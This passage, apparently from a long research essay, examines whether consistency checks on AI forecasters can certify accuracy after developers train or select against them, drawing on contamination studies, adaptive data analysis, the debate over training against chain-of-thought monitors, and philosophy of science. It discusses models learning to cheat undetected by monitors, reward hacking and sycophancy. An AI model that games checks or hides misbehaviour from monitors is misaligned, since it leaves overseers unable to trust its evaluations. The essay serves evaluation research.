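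Splitting the work among several teams weakens the protection further. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of instances the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company whose ten teams each kept their own Ladder would need about ten times as many instances, so it should keep one record for all ten teams.

### What these guarantees leave out

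Both proofs assume that the reserved instances are independent draws from one distribution, such as the conditional probability questions that one generator produces about a given range of topics. They show that the measured failure rate is close to the rate on further questions from the same generator. Questions that test a new relation type come from a different distribution, so the proofs don't apply to them.

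They also don't cover whether passing the check means the forecasts are sound. A forecaster that has learned to answer 50% to everything never fails a paraphrase instance. Thresholdout would correctly report a failure rate of about 0%, but that would be no reason to trust the forecasts.

Using two relation types in the same program doesn't solve this. The theorem for Thresholdout holds for any open set, so a developer could make negation the open set and conditional probability the reserved one. But a model's failure rates on the two would usually differ by more than the threshold, so almost every query would use up part of the budget. With a budget of 10, the program would stop after about ten models.

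### Checks that end up in later training data

Once an evaluator publishes check instances, as Paleka and colleagues did with their 3,000, anyone who collects training data from the web may pick them up. This has happened with ordinary benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which developers offer as a starting point for further training. Each model was given a few solved examples and one test question, then allowed to keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their reference answers, that were not in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

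Counting every reproduced question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average score on 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last of the four models. The other models lost 1.3 to 5.0 points. The drop doesn't measure how much the leak raised ERNIE's score, because ERNIE might have solved some of those questions anyway. The method also misses memorized material that a model reproduces in different words.

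In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of exposure using 2,048 groups of new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and nothing in the task to show which was right. Singh trained one copy of a language model on the answers for half of the groups and a second copy on the answers for the other half, so each task had an exposed and an unexposed model. Exposure raised accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points from the 25% expected from guessing. Rewording a leaked instance doesn't make it fresh, since the gain was still 3 to 10 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and 3 to 6 points when Singh changed the names and structure of the data.

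Unlike these tests, consistency checks have no answer key to memorize, so a model that has seen the questions still has to produce the probabilities. But it may also have seen the condition the answers must meet, examples of answers that meet it, and the generator's usual phrasing. Nobody seems to have measured how much this exposure helps.

The closest evidence concerns training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on such duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the half without duplicates. It didn't rise on TrueDetective, a related test, but that comparison is weak because the model scored close to chance there.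 When duplicates made up 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimate for real training data, accuracy on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points.

If consistency checks behave similarly, a developer who accidentally trains on some published instances of a relation type will also get better results on private instances of that type. The improvement might not extend to other relation types.

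Developers usually filter test material out of training data by looking for matching text, which works badly for reworded material. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on duplicates they had found in Olmo 3's training data, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Filtering can also miss exact copies. The researchers found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the Olmo team used to evaluate the model, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The team has since fixed the error.

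Keeping instances private doesn't fully prevent contamination either. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that blog posts, teaching materials and published solutions can preserve the structure of a test's problems. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that tests with restricted access can still reach new models through merged datasets or training on another model's outputs.

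Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that a private test set prevents only direct training on the test items. In forecasting, the other routes to contamination they list would include training on the articles behind the questions, on reports of how the events turned out, and on many other questions with the same template. A model can also find the material during the test, for example by searching the web. A forecaster that already knows the outcomes can give probabilities close to 0 or 1 and easily pass most consistency checks.

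Angulo and colleagues recommend testing for familiar templates by choosing harmless changes in advance, such as new names and numbers, and reporting scores with and without them. Developers seldom disclose enough for outsiders to judge such risks. Two outside coders audited 41 documents, about half released by AI organizations and the rest evaluation papers, and found that none addressed all five routes. The coders often disagreed about which questions applied to a document, so the audit's detailed percentages are less reliable.

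Relation types can't be kept secret, because probability textbooks explain them, but this need not be a problem. A model that learns from a textbook how to combine probabilities, and does so when it forecasts, forecasts more soundly. Exposure reduces a check's diagnostic value when it teaches the model to recognize the check and give answers that satisfy it.

### How one developer separates training from evaluation

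In its 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it excludes public evaluation datasets from training by searching for canary strings, unique character sequences that publishers put in test files for this purpose. It also says it built no close copies of its alignment evaluations for training. A blog post about a test or a reworded version of the test could still enter the training data, because it usually won't contain the canary string.

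Anthropic also separates the checks that discover problems from the tests it uses to compare fixes. If an audit or the monitoring of deployed models reveals a problem, staff write a simple test that recreates it and compare possible fixes on that test. The training data for the fix come from a third source. The company doesn't use the original audit or monitoring to train the model or to compare fixes.

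Suppose conditional probability is a reserved relation type, and a forecaster fails it whenever the condition concerns interest rates. The developer could write a separate test for this problem without using the reserved instances. A later pass on those instances would still be somewhat weaker evidence, because the developer used their results to decide what to fix.

This separation can also fail by accident. Anthropic's policy is not to train against a model's written reasoning, but a technical error gave the reward code access to that reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models. Anthropic considers the overall risk that the model overfitted to its alignment evaluations low, but outsiders have only the company's own, partly redacted account. Anyone who reserves a consistency check should search the training data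 and reward code for it, and not rely only on the plan to keep it out of training.

### When training on one measure weakens another

A private check can lose value even if nobody has used it for selection. Experiments from July 2026 showed that measures of alignment can become worse at distinguishing good behavior from bad when developers train a model on a different measure.

In the earlier example with two checks, 34% of models were sound after training on the first check. Among the models that also passed the second check, 82% were sound. If that training also raises the share of unsound models that pass the second check from 10% to 50%, the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 9 to 1.8, and only 48% of the models that pass are sound.

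The training would seem to the developer to have gone especially well, because the pass rate on the reserved check would be 64% instead of 37%. A developer who assumed that the check still worked as before would calculate that 67% of all models and 95% of those that passed were sound, when the true figures are 34% and 48%.

To detect the problem, the developer needs models that other evidence has shown to be unsound, such as forecasters with poor Brier scores on resolved questions. The developer can train 20 of them on the training relation, confirm that they are still inaccurate, and give them the reserved check. About two will pass if the unsound pass rate is still 10%, and about ten will pass if it has risen to 50%. Treating six or more passes as a warning would produce a false alarm about 1% of the time and miss the rise to 50% about 2% of the time.

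Smaller losses are harder to detect. A rise in the unsound pass rate from 10% to 20% lowers the chance that a passing model is sound from 82% to 70%, but the developer would need about 80 unsound models for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Models made unsound on purpose are easier to obtain, but they may not learn the same shortcuts as models that are unsound by accident.

Sometimes the developer can restore the check by changing its threshold. Suppose sound models have an average violation of 0.02 and unsound models 0.06, and the developer accepts models below 0.04. If training halves every model's violations, the typical unsound model now passes with 0.03, but a new threshold of 0.02 separates the two groups as well as the old one did. If training instead lowers the unsound models' violations to 0.02 and leaves the sound models' unchanged, no threshold can separate them. The developer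 needs models of known soundness to tell these cases apart.

### When to consult a reserved check

A developer who consults a reserved check only at the end of training may learn too late that the check has lost its value. Consulting it throughout training can give an earlier warning, but it also gives the developer more results to select on. If 20 checkpoints are equally good, the failure rate of the one with the fewest failures on 200 instances looks about 6 points better than it is, or just under 3 points better if any two checkpoints' scores have a correlation of 0.8.

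Opinions differ on how much harm repeated use does. MacDermott accepts that developers can overfit to a validation set, but says this is much less of a problem in practice than training on it. In the photo contest, Blum and Hardt found little overfitting after almost 1,800 entries, which supports his view. They suggest that people who only check whether a new model clearly beats the last one are in effect using the Ladder. Anthropic, however, warns that iterating frequently against an evaluation can have a similar effect to training on it when developers have many ways to adjust the training.

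In the photo contest, scores held up on more photos of the same kind. That result isn't enough for consistency checks, because a developer also needs to know whether passing a reserved check is still evidence of accuracy.

Getting less information from each use can limit the harm. Dwork and colleagues describe a second method, SparseValidate, which answers only yes-or-no questions about the reserved set and stops after a fixed number of alarms. If a developer makes up to ten checks during training and stops at the first alarm, there are only 11 possible histories: no alarm, or a first alarm at one of the ten checks. Suppose that, for a model chosen in advance, the failure rate measured on the reserved set has a 0.1% chance of being badly wrong. For a model that the developer chose after seeing one of these 11 histories, the chance is at most 11 times that, or 1.1%. If the developer instead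 saw the exact failure rate on 200 instances each time, there would be about 10²³ possible histories, and multiplying by that number would give no useful limit.

When a reserved check loses its value, violations can fall just as they would if the model were improving, so an alarm triggered by rising violations would miss the problem. A better alarm would trigger when violations on the reserved relation have fallen by more than, say, 20% while the Brier score on resolved questions has not improved. The developer should then stop counting a pass on that relation as evidence for this model. Adjusting the training until the alarm stops would make the alarm another optimization target.

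The developer can also save checkpoints during training and run the reserved check on all of them afterwards. This shows when violations began to fall without accuracy improving, and the results can't have influenced the run. But the developer finds the problem only after using the compute for the whole run, and going back to an earlier checkpoint because of its score would again use the check for selection.

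A developer who reserves several families of relations could check one throughout training and save another for a single test at the end. The first family gives early warning of problems on the second only if training affects both in similar ways, which the developer could test with smaller models before the main run. An outside evaluator could hold the final family and record each use, so that readers know how many models the developer tested on it.

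## Whether a check that was optimized against can certify anything

Suppose a forecaster finishes training and passes every consistency check it is given. The developer trained it on some of the relations, used others to choose between checkpoints, and left one family of relations for an outside evaluator to test. Certifying the forecaster means telling the people who will rely on it that a particular claim is true, such as that its forecasts for the 2030s are accurate. Researchers disagree about whether passing a check that developers optimized against, or a similar check, can support such a claim.

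### Only measures unlike anything in training

The strictest answer comes from a debate about inspecting how AI systems reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), tells developers to train a model on its final outputs and never on the techniques they use to examine how it produced them, because the model would learn to defeat those techniques. Applied to consistency checks, the argument has four premises:

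1. A pass is evidence that a model is sound only if unsound models tend to fail.
2. Training on a check teaches some unsound models to pass it.
3. Training on a similar check can do the same.
4. The developer can't tell from the passes how many models have learned this.

If all four hold, only a check unlike anything in training can certify a model. A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reaches this conclusion and urges developers to reserve at least one test and not to train "on anything remotely similar to it either". John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose views the essay discusses, objects even to training on ratings of a model's outputs, because this also rewards bad behavior that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find.

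The ten relation types that Paleka and colleagues use all follow from the rules of probability, so a literal reading of "remotely similar" would mean that training on negation disqualifies the other nine as checks, leaving only questions that have since resolved. A looser reading requires a way to measure similarity, and *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* explains why this is difficult. Two measures may miss the same misbehavior, or optimizing on one may make both worse. Before training, a developer can look for shared blind spots by running both checks on the same inaccurate forecasters and counting how many pass both, but finding out whether the checks get worse together requires training on one of them.

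The second premise is weaker for consistency than for the cases Mowshowitz had in mind. If a coding model earns a reward for cheating and loses it when a monitor detects the cheating, training favors cheating that the monitor doesn't detect. According to the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that rewards for a model's reasoning and rewards for its results are fine separately but should not be mixed. Accuracy and consistency don't conflict in this way, because the true probabilities satisfy every relation. Training therefore doesn't push a forecaster to hide anything, but the forecaster can still become consistent while remaining wrong.

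The fourth premise fails if the developer has models known from other evidence to be unsound, because the developer can put them through the same training and count how many pass the check. Without such a count, the strict rule is a reasonable precaution, though Neel Nanda doubts that it should apply only to some measures. He points out that all training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for good behavior, and that nobody yet knows the facts that determine which stand-ins are safe to use.

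### Many relations and one picture of the world

Paleka and colleagues are more hopeful about using many relations at once. Always answering 50% satisfies seven of their ten relation types and fails the other three. Other shortcuts presumably fail different ones, so fewer shortcuts pass every check as the developer adds relation types. Eventually, only a forecaster whose answers all come from one picture of the world should pass.

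Inferring accurate forecasts from a consistent picture of the world requires the further premise that the picture is mostly true. Paleka and colleagues expect varied checks to require a consistent world model, but they don't claim that this model is mostly true. Their run-time experiments led them to conclude that a forecaster can become consistent without forecasting any better. They also cite Raj and colleagues (2023), who found little or no correlation between paraphrase consistency and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This makes sense if a model has learned a misconception well enough to repeat it in any wording.

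*Position* gives another reason for optimism. It argues that models generalize better when they have to respect symmetries and logical dependencies, so training on some relations could improve answers elsewhere. Ideally, a model's factual answers would all depend on one internal state of the world, and learning a new fact would change every answer that depends on it. In the paper's example, a model that learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in the feudal period.

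The example also shows the problem with the missing premise. Meiji was not the last emperor, since his son succeeded him in 1912. A model that accepted that he was and reasoned consistently from it would also deny that Japan had an emperor in 1950, because consistency spreads errors as effectively as corrections.

### The limit on what consistency can show

No number of relation types can close this gap, as an example with two events shows. Let P be a rise in interest rates and Q a recession. A coherent forecaster gives each of the four possible worlds a probability, with the four adding up to one, and calculates every other answer from those numbers.

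| World | True chance | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Rates rise, recession | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Rates rise, no recession | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rates don't rise, recession | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Rates don't rise, no recession | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The forecaster ranks the possible worlds in the reverse order of their true probabilities. It puts the chance of a rate rise at 0.7 instead of 0.3, and the chance of a recession at 0.6 instead of 0.4. Yet it satisfies conditional probability, because it gives 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 to a recession if rates rise, and 0.7 × 0.57 = 0.4, the probability it gives to both happening. It also satisfies the other nine relation types. Its expected Brier score on the two basic questions is 0.325, where lower is better. A forecaster that always answers 50% would be more accurate, with a score of 0.25, even though it fails three of the ten relation types.

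The same holds for any number of events. A relation that follows from the axioms of probability is true for every way of dividing probability among the possible worlds, including ways that are far from the truth. By de Finetti's theorem, a forecaster avoids guaranteed losses exactly when its answers match one of these divisions. De Finetti accepted that coherence is the only logical requirement on a person's probabilities, and that two coherent people can disagree about almost everything.

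This puts a ceiling on the evidence. Let c be the share of unsound models that are coherent. They pass every valid check, so no collection of consistency checks can have a likelihood ratio above

1/c.

Suppose 10% of models are sound and always pass. If 5% of the unsound models are coherent, a sound model is at most 20 times as likely to pass every check as an unsound one, and a model that passes has at most a 69% chance of being sound. If training makes 60% of the unsound models coherent, those limits fall to 1.7 times and 16%. Adding relation types doesn't raise the limits, because the coherent unsound models satisfy those relations too.

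Relations from outside probability theory may also have this limit. A forecaster with a false picture of the world may predict its own forecasts perfectly, and so pass a check that compares those predictions with the forecasts. To reject such a forecaster, a check has to include some information about the world, which makes it partly a test of accuracy.

Even a little information can help, though, because when some of a forecaster's answers are accurate, coherence can force others to be accurate too. Suppose good historical data show that P has a chance of 0.3 and "P and Q" a chance of 0.12, and the forecaster gives both numbers. If it also satisfies conditional probability, its answer for "Q given P" must be 0.12/0.3 = 0.4, which is correct even though nobody checked it directly. Consequence guarantees less, because if P implies Q and 0.3 is correct for P, the forecaster's answer for Q must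 be at least 0.3 but could still be far too high.

### Whether accuracy is the easiest way to become coherent

A defender of consistency training can grant all this and reply that training finds solutions that are easy to learn, not every possible solution. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of mostly true text, so learning false answers that are consistent across thousands of questions might be harder than correcting the errors in what it has learned. If so, c would stay small even after consistency training.

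One difficulty is that a consistency reward is the same for all coherent answers. It pushes a model towards coherence, but once there, nothing in the reward favors the true picture over a false one. *Position* acknowledges the risk of trivial solutions and recommends adding an ordinary objective based on known answers or rewards. One version of the combined objective is

performance on the ordinary objective + λ × average consistency score,

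where λ sets how much consistency matters. Any pull towards the truth then comes from the ordinary objective, the model's starting beliefs, or what the network finds easy to learn.

How much coherence can improve accuracy depends on the kind of errors a model makes. There are 14 distinct statements about two events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as P, "not P" and "exactly one of P and Q". If the probabilities are coherent, three numbers determine all 14. If the model's 14 errors are independent and equally large, moving its answers to the nearest coherent set removes 11/14 (79%) of the squared error on average, ignoring the requirement that probabilities stay between 0 and 1. If the errors all come from one consistent set of false beliefs, the answers are already coherent and the correction removes nothing.

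The most direct evidence from forecasting doesn't support the reply. Yuan and colleagues added a consistency penalty, which reduced violations but didn't measurably improve accuracy. Results from other tasks are mixed. Rewarding agreement improved Shafayat and colleagues' model at first but then ruined it, and Elazar and colleagues' most consistent model was also their least accurate.

To test the reply more cleanly, a developer could give a forecaster a false belief, for instance by fine-tuning it on invented articles in which central banks raise rates far more often than they do. The developer would then train two copies on the same questions, one with a consistency reward and one without. If accuracy is the easiest way to become coherent, the copy trained for consistency should lose more of the false belief and forecast interest rates better than the control. If the belief instead spreads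 to related forecasts, such as those about mortgages and unemployment, training has made the model's forecasts consistent with an error. Africa and Mani's results with planted flaws suggest that either could happen, since consistency training mostly reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy.

### Weighing better models against lost evidence

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes a position between these two. It grants that training on a measure makes the measure less informative, but predicts that this training will produce better models in some cases. Which effect is larger depends on the measure and on how the developer trains with it. The essay tentatively recommends training on some measures, perhaps many, and choosing which to keep out of training based on how closely their failures are correlated. MacDermott's comparison between rejecting models and training them is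 one consideration in that choice.

The essay describes each measure as accepting a set of possible behaviors. Training on several measures leads to a behavior that all of them accept, and if the measures are strong and varied enough, most such behaviors may be good. The forecasters that satisfy every consistency relation are all the coherent ones, whether accurate or not, so the variety has to come from other kinds of measurement.

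Another commenter objected to the essay's suggestion that developers with enough varied measures could train on all of them. The commenter argued that developers need a measure held out of training to say that good behavior is more likely than hidden misbehavior. Without one, the natural assumption after optimizing hard on a measure is that the problem still exists and the measure no longer detects it. The commenter conceded that many measures may already be too closely correlated for any to be usefully held out, but thought that developers who give up on holding measures out should admit that they are in an emergency.

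The essay's author replied that a held-out measure may not be as essential for alignment as a held-out test set is in ordinary machine learning, and called the comparison an analogy. The author offered a competing analogy, that parents don't usually avoid teaching their children good behavior in some situations just to see whether the rest of their upbringing has worked. The author admitted that this isn't a clean argument, and added that developers can also learn something by reasoning about what a training method is likely to produce.

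Part of this dispute comes from confusing two decisions. A developer deciding how to train wants the best model, and training on every available measure may produce it. Someone deciding whether to rely on the finished model needs evidence about that model, and an argument that the training should have worked is weaker evidence than a test the model could have failed. The analogy with parents has the same weakness, because parents see how their children behave for years afterwards in situations they never rehearsed, while a forecast for 2035 may guide decisions long before anyone can check it.

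### Evidence used to build a hypothesis

Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar problem, in which a scientist adjusts a theory until it fits the data and then cites the fit as support. Three accounts of when and why this is wrong lead to different conclusions about a trained check.

John Worrall argues in *New Evidence for Old* (2002) and other work that data used to fix the details of a theory don't support the general idea behind it. He discusses Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who proposed that God created the rocks with the fossils already in them. This proposal fits any fossil, because the believer uses the fossils to work out the details of the creation. Someone who already accepts the idea can use the fossils to decide which version to hold, but the fossils give nobody else a reason to accept it.

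For a forecaster, the general idea is that a training method produces accurate models, and the details are the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights to make violations of the training relation small, so small violations of that relation aren't evidence that the method produces accurate models. A developer who responds to every violation with more training on that relation is in Gosse's position, because no result on the relation could count against the method.

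Worrall judges evidence by whether the theory's builder used it, regardless of when it was discovered. So a relation from a textbook can support a model as well as a secret one can, if nobody used it to train or select the model. But a relation that follows from the training relations adds little support.

Deborah Mayo, in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), thinks that Worrall's condition excludes too much. A teacher who calculates her students' average exam score builds her claim about the average entirely from the data, yet the data support it as well as they possibly could. Mayo's criterion is severity. A claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and would probably have fit it less well had the claim been false.

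By this standard, whether a trained check is a good test depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a forecaster trained on negation passes 500 fresh negation instances. This is a severe test of whether it applies the rule to new questions of this kind, since a model that had only memorized its training pairs would fail. But many inaccurate models would also pass, so the same result is only weak evidence that its forecasts are accurate. For a simple pass-or-fail test, severity is one minus the pass rate of unsound models. If training raises that rate from 10% to 55%, severity falls from 0.90 to 0.45.

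Severity also depends on how many models the developer tried. Suppose a developer's methods never produce a sound model, and unsound models pass 10% of the time. With up to ten attempts, the developer has a 65% chance of getting a pass, so Mayo would consider the eventual pass the result of a weak test. Under Bayes' rule, the earlier failures make no difference if the attempts are independent, as in MacDermott's example. If the attempts might share a flaw, the number of failures matters under both Mayo's account and Bayes' rule.

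Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), trace the problem to overfitting. They compare a scientist who fits a curve to all the data with one who fits a curve to part of the data and predicts the rest. If we don't know how the first scientist chose her curve, she may have made it too complicated to match random bumps in the data. The second scientist's successful prediction is a sign that he didn't overfit in this way. But if we know that the first scientist balanced fit against simplicity properly, her curve can be at least as trustworthy as his, because she used more data.

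This supports the essay's suggestion that understanding the training method can partly replace a reserved test. But Hitchcock and Sober discuss overfitting, in which a curve fails on new data from the same source. A forecaster can satisfy negation on every new question and still be wrong about the world, so ruling out overfitting doesn't establish accuracy.

The table applies the three accounts to the claim that a forecaster is accurate.

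| What the forecaster passes | Worrall | Mayo | Hitchcock and Sober |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances it trained on | No support, since training used them | Weak test | High risk of overfitting |
| Fresh instances of a training relation | No new support, since training used the relation | Weak test | Little sign of overfitting |
| A reserved relation with spillover | Support, since nobody used the relation | Weak test | Little sign of overfitting |
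| A reserved relation without spillover | Support | Severe if most unsound models fail | Little sign of overfitting |

Spillover, where training on one relation teaches unsound models to pass another, separates the accounts most clearly. A defender of Worrall could reply that the developer had used the reserved relation indirectly, but to decide how much that matters, we would need to know how many unsound models now pass, which is Mayo's question. Her account fits trained checks best, but it is also the most demanding, because it requires measuring the pass rate of unsound models after training.

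### What a certificate would have to contain

A certificate needs at least four parts, shown here for an invented forecaster.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On yes-or-no questions about economic policy that resolve within a year, its Brier score is below 0.18 |
| Exposure history | Trained on negation, paraphrase and consequence; tested once on conditional probability, after training; two earlier models failed that test |
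| Pass rates of known models after the same training | 27 of 30 sound models and 8 of 40 unsound models pass conditional probability |
| Measured transfer | Conditional probability violations are 12% lower than in a control trained without a consistency reward; the Brier score is unchanged |

**The claim.** The trained check alone can support some claims. A company that sets prices from a model's forecasts may mainly want to know that the forecasts won't contradict each other. If the model fails 15 of 500 fresh negation instances, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such questions is between about 2 and 5%, however much the developer trained on negation. The claim in the table is about accuracy, so it also needs the other three parts.

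In the example, 90% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones pass, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. A reader who starts with a one-in-three chance that the model is sound should raise it to 69% after a pass. If only 10% of unsound models passed before training, a reader who relied on that older figure would raise it to 82%. The samples are also small, so the pass rates are uncertain. At the unfavorable ends of the 95% ranges, about 73% for sound models and 36% for unsound ones, the ratio is only about 2 and the chance of soundness about 51%.

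The unsound models have to resemble the ones the certificate is meant to exclude. Merely noisy forecasters will fail the check often and make it look good. The sample should include models with a coherent but false picture of the world, such as the one trained on invented articles about central banks, because these are the hardest for consistency checks to reject.

The two earlier failures in the exposure history can matter more than anything else in the certificate. If the three models are independent, the chance of soundness is still 69%. If they share whatever makes them sound or unsound, each failure divides the odds of soundness by eight, because 80% of unsound models fail and only 10% of sound ones do. The chance of soundness after the final pass is then about 3%, which a developer would hide by leaving out the failures.

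Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom the essay quotes, suggests examining a model more strictly the more rounds of fine-tuning it has gone through. He compares this to the Bonferroni correction in statistics, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of attempts. If 5% of unsound models pass a check, a developer who tries ten independent unsound models has a 40% chance that at least one passes. To keep that chance at 5%, the developer needs a check that only 0.5% of unsound models pass. Millidge also suggests keeping some tests out of training and stopping the whole process if a model fails any of them.

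Developers can also get the history wrong. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can accidentally optimize on properties they meant to reserve in many ways, and that the evaluations can then be badly misleading. One risk it describes is training on examples that superficially resemble the test cases. For consistency checks, the history should therefore name the generator that produced the training and evaluation instances, and record who searched the training data and reward code for the reserved relation.

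**Transfer.** In the example, violations of the reserved relation fell slightly while accuracy stayed the same. This suggests mild spillover, consistent with the rise in the unsound pass rate from 10% to 20%. If violations had fallen by 60% with no gain in accuracy, readers would have reason to doubt the pass rates too, unless the developer had measured them on models that went through exactly the same training. Reporting transfer alongside the pass rates gives readers a way to notice when one of them is wrong.

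Nobody can yet fill in the third part for forecasts about the 2030s, because nobody knows which models are sound on those questions. A developer can certify accuracy on questions that resolve within a year and coherence on questions about 2035. To certify accuracy on the 2035 questions as well, the developer has to assume that short-range skill carries over to long range, and should state this assumption separately because no consistency check tests it.
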